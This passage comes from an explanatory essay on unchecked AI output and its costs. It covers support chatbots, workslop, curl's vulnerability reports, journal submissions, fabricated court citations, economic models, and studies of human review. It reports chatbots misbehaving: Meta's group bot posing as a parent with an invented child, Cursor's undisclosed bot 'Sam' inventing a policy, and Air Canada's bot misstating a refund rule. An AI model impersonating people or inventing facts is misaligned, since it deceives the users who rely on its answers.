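The parents had asked each other the question, and nobody at Meta had read the answer. Anyone who relied on it would have been choosing a school based on claims from a parent who did not exist. The answer meets Willison's test and also the law professors' test, because readers had to check it themselves.

Hern and Milmo's distinction does hold for a chatbot that someone opens on purpose. A person who asks ChatGPT for a soup recipe has requested the reply, knows what wrote it, and can judge it before cooking. A company's support bot falls in between, because customers asked a question but may have hoped a person would answer.

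### Why nobody reads every reply

An editor has to read an article only once. At $40 an hour, 15 minutes of review costs $10, or a tenth of a cent per reader if the article has 10,000 readers. A chat reply usually has one reader, and the next customer needs a different reply.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said that its bot handled 2.3 million customer service chats in its first month, according to Customer Experience Dive, and that it did the work of 700 human agents. Suppose a reviewer needed two minutes per chat and worked 160 hours a month. Reviewing every chat would take:

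2,300,000 × 2 ÷ 60 ÷ 160 ≈ 479 reviewers

That is over two-thirds of the agents whose work the bot was supposed to do, and customers would have to wait for a reviewer before each reply. Companies therefore have to use their judgment elsewhere. They can decide what the bot may answer, test it, monitor it in use, and pass some conversations to a person.

Tarre (2026), in *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI*, describes a fairly careful design. Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest, sorts over two million conversations a month by type of request. A bot answers simple questions, looking up current public information when needed. Fraud disputes follow a fixed procedure. If a customer's words suggest they are vulnerable, a specialist takes over with the context of the conversation.

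Meta's one-hour rule for its group bot was based on time instead, so the bot also replied to people who wanted personal experience, which it could only make up. Casey Fiesler, who wrote the article in The Conversation, studies online communities and AI ethics. In University of Colorado Boulder's *#Chatterbots*, she gives Meta some credit for clearly labelling the account as AI, but argues that the company should have expected the bot to impersonate a parent, because language models predict the next word instead of retrieving facts. Readers who see the label know to be careful, but an answer based on an invented child is still unsuitable.

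Testing finds common faults more easily than rare ones. If testers read *n* randomly chosen conversations and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be about 3 ÷ *n*, since a bot with that error rate would pass the test 5 percent of the time. If they read 300, the error rate could still be about 1 percent, which would mean 20,000 bad conversations a month for a bot that handles two million.

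When a company doesn't test its AI system enough, its customers find the faults. McDonald's tried AI ordering at its drive-throughs for three years before ending the effort, according to *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025). The system made errors that customers could at least see, such as trying to add bacon to an ice cream and giving one customer an order of 260 Chicken McNuggets.

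Monitoring usually means reading a sample of live conversations. In a random sample of 2,000 out of two million a month, a fault that affects 1 percent of conversations would appear about 20 times. A fault that affects one in 10,000 would reach 200 customers a month, but the sample would have only an 18 percent chance of including any of them (1 − 0.9999^2,000). Complaints are a better way to find rare faults, if somebody reads them. Otherwise customers keep encountering a mistake that others reported weeks ago.

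Handing a customer over to a person can also fail. Melanie Warrick, co-founder of a healthcare start-up, stopped using the coding assistant Cursor after its support failed to fix a persistent error. She told Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, that support had sent her the same canned and probably AI-generated reply several times.

### A wrong refund rule and an invented policy

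Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The bot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual rule, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36 (sums in this case are in Canadian dollars), applied for a refund within a week, and exchanged emails with staff for months. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the bot had used "misleading words", but Moffatt still did not get the refund.

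Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's small claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot, an argument the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether the information comes from a page or a bot, and that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the bot accurate. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. It ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

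The decision is better evidence about responsibility than about generative AI. McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, a law firm's note on the case, points out that the decision leaves unclear whether the bot used AI. Liability on this scale also puts little pressure on a company to review its chats. If one chat in every 10,000 led to the same award, the cost would be about 8 cents a chat, while two minutes of review at $40 an hour would cost $1.33.

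The Cursor case did involve generative AI. In April 2025 a bug began logging customers out when they switched between devices. One customer who wrote to support received an email from "Sam", quoted by eWeek, stating that Cursor was designed to work with "one device per subscription". The company had no such policy, and it had not told customers that Sam was a bot. Goldman reports that some users cancelled their subscriptions and that a co-founder apologised on Reddit.

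The bot would have done less damage by saying "I don't know." Customers who believed the policy had no reason to ask again, and those who took the bug for a rule were less likely to report it to the company. Both cases became public because customers kept the bot's words and persisted, so we can't use them to estimate how often support bots make things up.

### Did companies go back to people?

Klarna often appears in articles about companies that regretted replacing staff with AI, such as IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026). There is some basis for this, since in May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that giving too much weight to cost had led to "lower quality" and promised that customers would always be able to reach a human. But Ivanova reports that only two new freelance agents had started by then. Klarna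 was still not replacing employees who left, and it called itself "very much still AI-first".

Accounts differ on what was wrong with Klarna's bot. Goldman quotes a security executive who attributes the company's reversal to complaints about hallucinations. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the bot in 2024, found none. He said it recited the company's documents exactly and then quickly passed him to a person, so he considered it little more than a filter. If his test was typical, the lower quality probably came more from shallow answers than from false ones.

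Klarna has since relied on the bot even more. The company reported 25 percent fewer repeat issues since the launch, and in November 2025 it told investors that the bot did the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million, according to Customer Experience Dive (2025). In its results for the last quarter of 2025, Klarna reported a headcount 49 percent lower than three years earlier. These are the company's own figures, and it wants investors to see AI as a success. Still, Klarna seems to have added an easier way to reach a person rather than gone back to human customer service.

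Commonwealth Bank did reverse its job cuts, though they were small. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot. The bank claimed the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, while staff reported rising workloads, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*. Their union said managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer calls. In August the bank admitted an error, apologised, and let the workers keep their jobs, Information Age reported.

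Both sides could have been right about the calls. Tarre reports that the bank's contact centre handled about 50,000 a day, so 2,000 fewer a week is a drop of under 1 percent, which ordinary growth could easily hide. The saving also looks small for 45 jobs. It comes to about nine calls per person each working day, which isn't a full day's work unless the calls were very long.

The bank has since automated more of its customer service through the sorting system that Tarre describes. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) reports that the bank has also cut more than 1,000 jobs in 2026 by the union's count, although the bank says that over 500 of those people moved to other roles. Many of the cuts were in technology, so they don't show that a bot has now taken over the call centre's work.

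### How well do bots do the job?

A company can count the conversations that never reached a person more easily than it can find out whether the customers got what they needed. Suppose 100 customers contact a bot. Seventy get the right answer, ten get a wrong answer and believe it, ten give up, and ten reach a person. The company can report that the bot handled 90 percent of contacts by itself, even though the bot solved only 70 percent of the problems.

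Commonwealth Bank says that 84.6 percent of customers' self-service messaging conversations in May 2026 were resolved within the messaging channel. Tarre does not report how the bank counts customers who gave up, or whether it asked customers if they considered the matter resolved.

Astvansh had the same difficulty in *Insights from Customers' Chats with Bots and Human Agents*, which studied 478,781 chats from an American shoe retailer in 2020 and 2021. Of the 438,712 chats that began with a bot, 22 percent went on to a human agent. The other 78 percent never reached one, but some of those customers presumably closed the window. Customers particularly wanted an agent for questions about shipping and payment. The bot was also wordier, averaging about 65 words per chat compared with an agent's 20. The retailer used a basic question-and-answer bot from before ChatGPT, so the 22 percent is mostly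 of historical interest.

Customers' opinion of a bot also depends on what they think it is for. Astvansh describes a 2019 field experiment in which a bot sold as much as experienced staff, and four times as much as inexperienced staff, when customers didn't know it was a bot. Telling them made them nearly 80 percent less likely to buy. This gives companies a financial reason to invent someone like Sam.

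In later work from 2023, which Astvansh also summarises, Castelo and colleagues found that people rated bots lower because they believed companies were saving money at their expense. Customers no longer rated bots lower when the company passed on some of the saving as a discount, and they preferred the bot when it gave better service than a person.

Companies can also give the AI to their staff instead of their customers. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer gradually introduced a tool that suggested replies. Agents with the tool resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average. Less experienced agents worked faster and better, while the most skilled worked slightly faster but slightly worse.

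This arrangement keeps human review, because an agent sees each suggestion and decides whether to use it, but it saves much less money than a bot that works alone. If each agent resolves 15 percent more issues per hour, 87 agents can do the work of 100. Klarna, by contrast, let a bot handle two-thirds of its chats.

The best evidence in favour of replacing a person comes from job interviews. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to a human recruiter, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. AI interviews led to 12 percent more job offers, 18 percent more people starting work, and 17 percent more people still in the job after 30 days. Of the applicants given a choice, 78 percent picked the AI.

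Human recruiters evaluated the interviews and made the hiring decisions in all three groups. The AI only asked the questions, which is a fairly predictable task. The experiment therefore shows that a bot can do part of a person's job very well and that people may not mind, but it doesn't test a bot that also makes the hiring decision.

### When people want a person

Many people who post in a support group want the company of others in the same situation as well as information. Fiesler has type 1 diabetes and follows Facebook groups where parents of young children with the disease ask how to manage it. Members answer from experience, often adding something like "We've all been there." Those words are comforting only because they are true, and a bot that writes them has no such experience. Fiesler calls it "borderline cruel" for a bot to claim that experience in a reply.

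A more accurate model would not solve this problem. Even if everything Meta's bot wrote about The Anderson School had been correct, the New York parent would still not have heard from another parent. A better bot could have listed published facts about the school and left members to describe their experiences, which would have been useful and honest.

Fiesler cites studies of fathers, LGBTQ+ young people and people with chronic illnesses who valued online groups partly for the sense of belonging. She also mentions patients who sometimes found a health chatbot's expressions of empathy insincere or offensive. These studies support her view of what people want from such groups, but they don't measure how much worse off members would be if bots wrote some of the replies.

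The usual defense is that the alternative is often no contact at all. This argument is stronger for someone who faces months on a waiting list for therapy than it is for Meta's bot. Meta could say that its bot answered only when nobody else had, but an hour is not long to wait for busy parents to reply, and other members may assume that the question is settled once an answer sits at the top of the comments.

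*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) compared a chatbot called Therabot with a waiting list in 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, the people with the chatbot had improved more. The trial is good evidence that this bot was better than waiting, but it did not compare the bot with a therapist. Specialists had also spent years developing Therabot, and staff monitored the conversations so that they could step in.

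Evidence on companionship is more mixed. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person did. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks and found that the heaviest users were lonelier and spent less time with other people. Participants chose how much to use it beyond a daily minimum, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use rather than the reverse.

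A chatbot companion can help on a bad evening and still be a poor substitute for friends over several years, and a four-week study can't rule that out. Someone who knowingly chooses a tested companion is not receiving slop, whatever its long-term effects, but a lonely person who believes the companion is human has not made that choice.

### What separates a useful bot from slop

A chatbot that takes a person's place is useful when users know it is a chatbot and can decline to use it, when it is competent at the task, when users can reach a person who can help, and when somebody is accountable for its mistakes. The table applies these conditions to the main cases.

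| Bot | User's choice | Competence at the task | Working route to a person | Someone answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's group bot | No: members had asked each other, though administrators could turn it off | None, when the question called for experience | Yes: other members could still reply | Unclear |
| Air Canada's bot | Partly: Moffatt also phoned the airline | Wrong about refunds | Partly: staff replied but did not resolve the claim | Yes, once a tribunal insisted |
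| Cursor's "Sam" | No: customers were not told it was a bot | No: it invented a policy | Not for at least one customer | A co-founder, after public complaints |
| Klarna's bot since May 2025 | Yes, if Klarna keeps its promise | Apparently good for routine questions | Yes, if Klarna keeps its promise | Klarna |
| AI job interviewer | Yes, for applicants in the choice group | Yes, judging by later hiring and retention | Recruiters assessed every interview | The recruiters |

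How much each condition matters depends on the stakes. Few people need a choice between a bot and a person to find out when a bank branch closes, and a wrong answer would mean a wasted trip. A bot that handles a fraud dispute or a refund after a death should meet all four conditions.

Letting customers reach a person also can't make up for a bot that is bad at its task. Customers ask for a person when they notice that something is wrong, as the one with 260 Chicken McNuggets surely did. But Moffatt had no reason to doubt the 90-day rule before paying for the flights, and a Cursor customer who believed Sam would have seen no reason to complain further.

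## Who does the work that the producer skipped?

When a sender skips review, the recipients usually end up doing it, and together they can spend far more time than the sender saved. Suppose a manager generates a memo for 20 colleagues, and editing it would take her 30 minutes. If she sends it unedited and each colleague loses 5 minutes working out what it means, they lose 100 minutes in total, more than three times what she saved.

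Skipping the edit doesn't always waste time overall. The expected loss is:

Minutes lost = readers × chance that the memo needs work × minutes each reader loses

If every unedited memo causes confusion, editing saves time overall once there are more than six readers. If only one memo in five does, 20 readers lose an average of 20 minutes in total, and the manager is right to skip the edit. But she has little reason to work this out, because she saves the 30 minutes and her colleagues lose the time.

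Recipients are also badly placed to do the work. The manager knows which client she meant, while her colleagues have to guess or ask, and several of them may make the same correction without knowing it. A colleague who misses a mistake loses no time at first but may act on it, and the formula leaves out any harm that results.

### Workslop

Researchers at BetterUp Labs and Stanford's Social Media Lab coined the word "workslop" for generated work documents that look finished but leave the real work to the colleague who receives them. In August and September 2025 they surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers online. According to BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions*, 40 percent had received workslop in the previous month, and each incident took about two hours to resolve. The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team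 morale, study finds* reports that respondents estimated 15.4 percent of the work content they received was workslop. Coworkers sent 40 percent of it, and staff sent another 18 percent to their managers.

BetterUp also gives a monthly cost of $186 per employee and an annual cost of $9 million for a company with 10,000 staff. The two figures fit together if the $186 applies only to the 40 percent who received workslop:

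10,000 × 40% × $186 × 12 ≈ $8.9 million

This estimate relies on what people remembered about a single month, not on timed work, and respondents could not always know whether a colleague had used AI. Vague memos wasted time before ChatGPT too, so people might have lost some of those two hours anyway. The $9 million also leaves out whatever time the senders saved. If a sender saved three hours on a document that took its recipient two hours to deal with, the company saved an hour overall.

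BetterUp sells a coaching platform as the remedy, so it benefits from a large figure. The survey is decent evidence that many office workers feel burdened by their colleagues' AI use, but weak evidence of what this costs a company.

Office workers have some reason to check what they send, because colleagues remember who sent it. Recipients of workslop said they then saw the senders as less creative, capable and reliable, according to 404 Media's *AI ‘Workslop’ Is Killing Productivity and Making Workers Miserable*. An anonymous content farm has no reputation to lose. Companies can also pay outsiders to do the skipped work. Fortune (2025) mentions freelancers who say clients hire them to clean up workslop, often at premium rates.

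### Security reports

curl is a free program that transfers data over the internet, and phones, cars and televisions all contain it. From 2019 its maintainers paid rewards to people who reported security flaws. By July 2025 the scheme had found 81 real vulnerabilities and paid over $90,000, as curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). But only about 5 percent of that year's reports had turned out to be real, compared with roughly 15 percent in 2024. The maintainers therefore had to read about 20 reports to find one vulnerability, up from about seven.

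Stenberg classified about 20 percent of the 2025 reports as AI slop. Removing them would have raised the share of real vulnerabilities only from 5 to about 6 percent, so the slop he could identify doesn't explain most of the fall. He suspected that AI had helped write many of the other bad reports, but he couldn't be certain.

The project ended the rewards on 1 February 2026. In March it went back to taking reports through the platform HackerOne, and their quality improved sharply. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April, 15 to 16 percent of the reports described real vulnerabilities, and the volume of reports was about twice that of 2025. Ending the rewards may have driven away people who were only after money. But maintainers of many other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they had seen the same trend, so better AI tools probably explain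 more of the change.

Better reports increased the maintainers' workload. In May 2026 they were getting more than one a day, four to five times the rate of 2024, and Stenberg wrote that his wife had said for the first time that she was concerned about his working hours. The maintainers then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. Stenberg called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while in a post on his blog, which also carries *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). Since 26 October the maintainers have asked people to post less serious flaws publicly so that others can help assess them. By November they had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, as many as the reward scheme had found in roughly its first six years.

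That month Anthropic scanned curl's code at the project's request and reported 45 vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers found that five were real vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs. Following the advice in the remaining report would have created the flaw it described.

Stenberg doesn't call reports like these slop, because they are typically accurate. They often include a working demonstration of the problem, which is a real check. But senders often leave maintainers to find the main point in hundreds of lines of text and decide how much the problem matters. This work makes the software safer for users, but curl is an example of how recipients can be overwhelmed even when most of what they receive is accurate.

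### Journals

The management journal *Organization Science* received 42 percent more submissions from January 2024 to November 2025 than from January 2022 to November 2023. Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *More Versus Better*, attribute nearly all of the rise to AI-assisted papers. The earlier period includes ChatGPT's first year, so this isn't a clean comparison of submissions before and after its release.

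The researchers, who serve on the journal's AI task force, ran the abstracts through an AI detector called Pangram. In a sample of 230 full manuscripts, those with high-scoring abstracts usually showed heavy AI use in the rest of the paper. The table covers papers submitted after ChatGPT came out. A desk rejection is when an editor rejects a paper without sending it to reviewers.

| AI score of abstract | Papers | Rejected at the desk | Invited to revise |
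|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Editors handled about 32 papers in the top band for every one they invited to revise, compared with eight in the lowest. These figures exaggerate the gap somewhat, since nearly a third of the top-band papers that went to reviewers had neither a rejection nor an invitation to revise, presumably because many were recent. Among papers with one of those decisions after review, editors invited revisions for 15 percent in the top band and 23 percent in the lowest.

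The rejection rates don't show that AI makes a given paper worse. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the link between AI use and editorial decisions was no longer statistically significant. Probably few authors submit enough papers both with and without AI for this comparison to detect a modest effect, but the result suggests that many heavy users would have had high rejection rates anyway. If so, AI adds to editors' work mainly by letting people submit more papers. The increase in AI writing was larger at business schools whose publishing patterns suggest strong pressure to publish in listed journals.

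Papers with more AI writing were also harder to read, according to a standard formula based on word and sentence length. Heavily AI-generated reviews became more common too, and they focused more on theory and less on data. An author who had written a careful paper could therefore receive feedback that nobody had thought much about.

Other journals show a similar pattern. A guest post in The Scholarly Kitchen (2026) reports that desk rejections rose 72 percent between 2022 and 2025, while total decisions rose 43 percent. Desk rejections per acceptance rose from 1.69 to 2.49, which implies that acceptances rose by only about 17 percent. The data aren't enough to determine how much of this is due to AI.

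### Courts

When a lawyer cites a case that doesn't exist, the other side's lawyers and the judge's staff have to search for it to find out that it's fake. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material. It contained 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

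The count for 2026 fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools, but the real fall may be smaller than it looks because recent figures are probably incomplete. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 at the end of 2025. Adding the 1,390 cases from 2026 gives about 2,100, so Charlotin apparently found more than 200 cases from before 2026 later. The counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way.

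Charlotin doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered", but his database can't include inventions that nobody noticed. Some that it does include passed through several people. In a Georgia dispute, the database attributes invented or misrepresented cases to both a prosecutor and a judge, and the state's Supreme Court threw out the trial court's order. A Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on sources that didn't exist. The parties in both disputes had to revisit questions they thought were settled.

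Courts can make the sender pay for some of the extra work. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge sanctioned a California lawyer for fictitious citations in an insurance dispute. The judge barred the lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered the lawyer to pay the other side's lawyers up to $10,000 in legal costs. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the people in Charlotin's database had no lawyer. In the entries from late April and early May 2026, people without lawyers usually got a warning, while lawyers often had to pay $1,000 or more.

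### When everyone has to sort

Unchecked content can harm even people who never open it, because it makes everything else harder to find. Zhang and Zhang (2026) built an economic model of this effect in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*.

1. Readers differ in how much they care about quality, and each decides whether to buy an article.
2. Producers differ in skill. Those who work by hand make better articles if they have more skill, but each improvement costs more than the last. Those who use AI pay very little, but they can't exceed a fixed limit on quality.
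3. The least skilled producers leave the market, the middle group uses AI and the most skilled keep working by hand. Hardly anyone makes articles slightly better than AI can.
4. AI content lowers prices. It also makes searching harder for every reader, including those who buy only human work.

A reader's net benefit from an article is:

Benefit = θq − p − β ln(1 + ηD)

Here θ is how much the reader values quality, *q* is the article's quality and *p* is its price. *D* is the amount of AI content and η (eta) sets its scale. β (beta) is the reader's sensitivity to noise, meaning how much trouble they have sorting good items from the rest.

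Suppose a good human article is worth 5 to a reader and sells for 2, so the reader's benefit is 3 when there is no AI content. AI content then floods the market until ηD reaches 9, and competition lowers the price of the human article to 1.50, which raises the benefit before sorting to 3.50. If β is 0.1, sorting reduces the benefit by 0.23, to 3.27. If β is 1, sorting reduces it by 2.30, to 1.20. If β is 2, sorting would reduce it by 4.61, which is more than the full 3.50, so the reader stops buying.

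Many other readers gain because they can now afford something. In the main simulation, the share of readers who buy anything rises from 14.4 to 48.2 percent, and total welfare (the gains of readers and producers together) rises by 261 percent. Welfare falls only when β is above a threshold. Zhang and Zhang did not estimate β from real readers, and they say they chose its value to produce a welfare curve that rises and then falls. Their model therefore shows that cheap generation could make people worse off overall, but we can't use it to determine whether this has happened.

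Several of the model's other assumptions matter too. In the model, AI costs 5 percent as much as human work and reaches at most 65 percent of its quality, which looks increasingly dated as AI improves. Every AI item counts as noise, even an excellent one, while bad human articles add none. A version in which only unchecked or unwanted items added noise would fit slop better.

This kind of loss can occur even when every item is checked. In *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, Vaccari (2026) models people who use AI to look capable, for instance in a cover letter. Suppose being taken for a strong candidate is worth 12 hours of effort, and each improvement to the letter takes a weak candidate four hours and a strong one two. A strong candidate can stand out by spending six hours on three improvements, because a weak candidate would need 12 hours to match them, as much as the result is worth.

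AI might then cut the time each improvement takes to two hours for the weak candidate and one and a half for the strong one. To stand out, the strong candidate now has to make six improvements, which takes nine hours. The employer learns the same thing as before, but the strong candidate has worked 50 percent longer. This example assumes that a better letter has no value in itself and that candidates have no other way to prove their ability. In practice, employers can use other evidence. Vaccari cites research by Cui and colleagues (2025), which found that written applications had become less informative and that employers were relying more on work histories.

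Andrew Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024) models how knowledge can become less varied when people choose between the full range of sources and a cheaper AI that mostly returns typical ideas. With the model's default settings, a 20 percent discount on the AI leaves public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount does. That number depends on the size of the discount, how many unusual ideas the AI leaves out, and how quickly people notice that unusual knowledge has become valuable. If they notice quickly, they go back to other sources and much of the damage disappears. Wright and colleagues' comparison of AI answers with search results supports the assumption that AI mostly returns typical ideas, though AI answers have been getting more varied.

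### When is it wrong to pass the work on?

Doctorow's complaint about coercing strangers into unpaid labour best fits people who can't easily refuse the work, often because they take their duties seriously. Someone who sees Shrimp Jesus can scroll past it. But a judge has to read what the parties file, and curl's maintainers feel obliged to fix real flaws, whoever finds them. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg writes that ignoring real vulnerabilities because AI found them would betray curl's users.

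Journals exist to sort good papers from bad ones, and students hand in weak essays so that teachers can correct them, so giving other people work to check isn't wrong in itself. But writing a paper used to take weeks, which limited how many one author could send to editors. Authors who can generate a paper in an afternoon no longer face that limit, so they need some other reason to limit what they submit.

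How much blame senders deserve depends partly on what else they could have done. A lawyer who files invented cases could have looked them up and is paid to do so. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer may not know how to check a citation, and courts seem to recognise this when they give a warning instead of a fine. An employee whose manager demands 30 reports a day may have no time to read them. In that case, the manager is more to blame than the employee for the burden on the people who receive the reports.

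Sometimes it would even be wrong to wait. Someone whose AI tool finds what looks like a dangerous flaw in widely used software, but who lacks the skill to confirm it, should tell the maintainers promptly. It takes a minute to explain what the tool found and say that nobody has verified it. The maintainers can then decide how much attention the report needs. They can't make that decision if the report is presented as though an expert had confirmed the flaw.

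### Can recipients use AI to sort it?

Recipients can also use AI to check what they receive, and this works well when a fact is easy to look up. Free Law Project, where Hicks's article appeared, offers free tools that check AI's legal work against real court records. These tools can confirm in seconds whether a case exists, so a court could catch many invented citations before anyone spends an hour looking for them. Hicks notes that AI also makes arguments that subtly hurt the client, and these are much harder to catch by looking things up.

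AI also helps recipients with harder work. Stenberg reports that AI reviewers often find another problem or two in a complicated change to curl after the human reviewers can find nothing more wrong with it. But he considers human reviews much better overall, and finds AI still bad at telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug, which is where the maintainers need the most help.

A filter can save a lot of reading and still let the workload grow. Suppose 100 reports arrive and 15 describe real vulnerabilities. If a filter passes 90 percent of the real ones and 10 percent of the others, the maintainers read about 22 reports instead of 100. They also miss one or two real vulnerabilities, which may be more than they can accept. If five times as many reports then arrive, they have to read about 110, more than they did before they had the filter.

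If AI checks do become cheap and reliable, it would usually make more sense for senders to run them than for recipients. The manager could check her memo once before sending it, while her 20 colleagues would each have to run their own check. If the software flagged a client's name as unclear, she could also correct it, because she knows which client she meant.

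## What does human review add, and when does it fail?

Human review helps most when the reviewer knows something the model does not, has time to use that knowledge, and can refuse to publish. It helps little when the reviewer is rushed or approves the content without reading it, and a reviewer who is worse at the task than the model can make the output worse. In experiments, people working with AI usually do better than people alone, but on average they do worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

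### What a reviewer does

Suppose the editor of a local paper has three AI drafts of a review of the café on Mill Street. She picks the liveliest and phones the café to check its opening hours. She adds that the coffee was cold when she tried it, and cuts a paragraph explaining where Mill Street is, because her readers live there. If the draft is still poor, she can choose not to print it. If she prints a mistake, the café's owner knows to call her. Machines can now do part of almost every one of these jobs.

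| Job | What a machine can do | What is left for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Choose among drafts | Rank them, or test them where a strict test exists, as in mathematics | Decide which is best where there is no such test |
| Check facts | Look up a court case, an address or a published figure | Find out things that nobody has published |
| Add missing context | Search the files it has access to | Supply what she saw, heard or decided |
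| Fit the piece to its reader | Change the length, tone and reading level | Know who the readers are and what they already know |
| Refuse publication | Block anything that fails a set test | Choose the test, and judge cases it does not cover |
| Answer for the result | Keep a record of the checks | Apologise, correct the mistake and pay for the damage |

An editor who has to approve 60 articles by five o'clock and may not reject any of them is really only proofreading.

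The $10 assumed earlier for reviewing an article is realistic if the reviewer only has to find faults. The copy-editors in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* earned $35 to $45 an hour and took 10 to 15 minutes to mark up a news article, which averaged 871 words. That is about $6 to $11 an article. They did not have to fix the faults or phone anyone, so a full edit would cost more.

### Do people and AI do better together?

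*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, AI did alone and the two did together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than either people or AI alone, whichever did better.

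In over 95 percent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion, much as a reviewer does. Two tasks from one of the experiments show how much the reviewer's ability matters.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Person deciding with AI's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% right | 73% right | 69% right |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% right | 73% right | 90% right |

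On 1,000 hotel reviews, the AI alone would get 730 right and a person with the AI would get 690, so people must have changed 40 more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In the bird task, people raised the AI's score by 17 points. The same pattern appeared across all the experiments. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

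The results also depended on the type of task. The human-AI combination did worse than the better of either alone when people chose from a fixed set of options. It did somewhat better when they created something, though that gain was small enough to be due to chance. Approving or rejecting a draft is a choice between options, while rewriting it is creative work, so these results are a reason to prefer editors who rewrite over managers who only approve.

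Most of these experiments used AI from before ChatGPT, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues counted only studies from 2022 and 2023. But in *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis with 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI and found similar results. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, so if scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 70 percent of people without it. In the 171 results that also measured AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

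A publisher deciding whether to pay for review needs to compare reviewed output with raw output, because a human-AI pair can do worse than an expert working alone and still improve a lot on the machine's draft. The 2026 update includes only peer-reviewed experiments, so many probably used models that were already old when the update came out.

In the 2026 data, results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. For example, a reporter might take notes at a council meeting and have a model turn them into paragraphs. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the better results are only correlated with dividing the work, since the experiments that did so may have differed in other ways.

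### What editing does to a draft

Professional writers can improve AI prose. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2024), they edited 1,057 paragraphs by three models of the time, including GPT-4o. The writers agreed on recurring faults such as clichés and unnecessary exposition. Experts largely preferred text that another expert had edited, though having a model revise the draft also showed promise.

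Most editors are not professional writers, and they may not edit much. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 297 people with some training in computer science each edited three research paper abstracts. Some edited the original human abstracts and others edited versions by GPT-4o. The researchers told only some people in each group which kind they had. Three reviewers who did not know the source then voted on each edited abstract. Editors earned a $15 bonus if one of their three abstracts, chosen at random, won at least two votes.

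Whether an abstract came from a person or a model made no difference to the reviewers' decisions. But editors who did not know the source changed the AI abstracts less than the human ones, often because they found the AI abstracts more readable. Editors who knew the source changed both kinds by similar amounts, mainly because they left the human abstracts alone more often. Knowing that an abstract came from a model had little effect on how much they changed it. Labelling a draft as AI-generated may therefore do less than one would hope to make a reviewer work harder on it.

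Editors revised every abstract in the trial, so the trial can't show how unedited ones would have done. Hazra and colleagues had also checked the excerpts the model worked from, which left the editors to improve the style rather than look for false claims.

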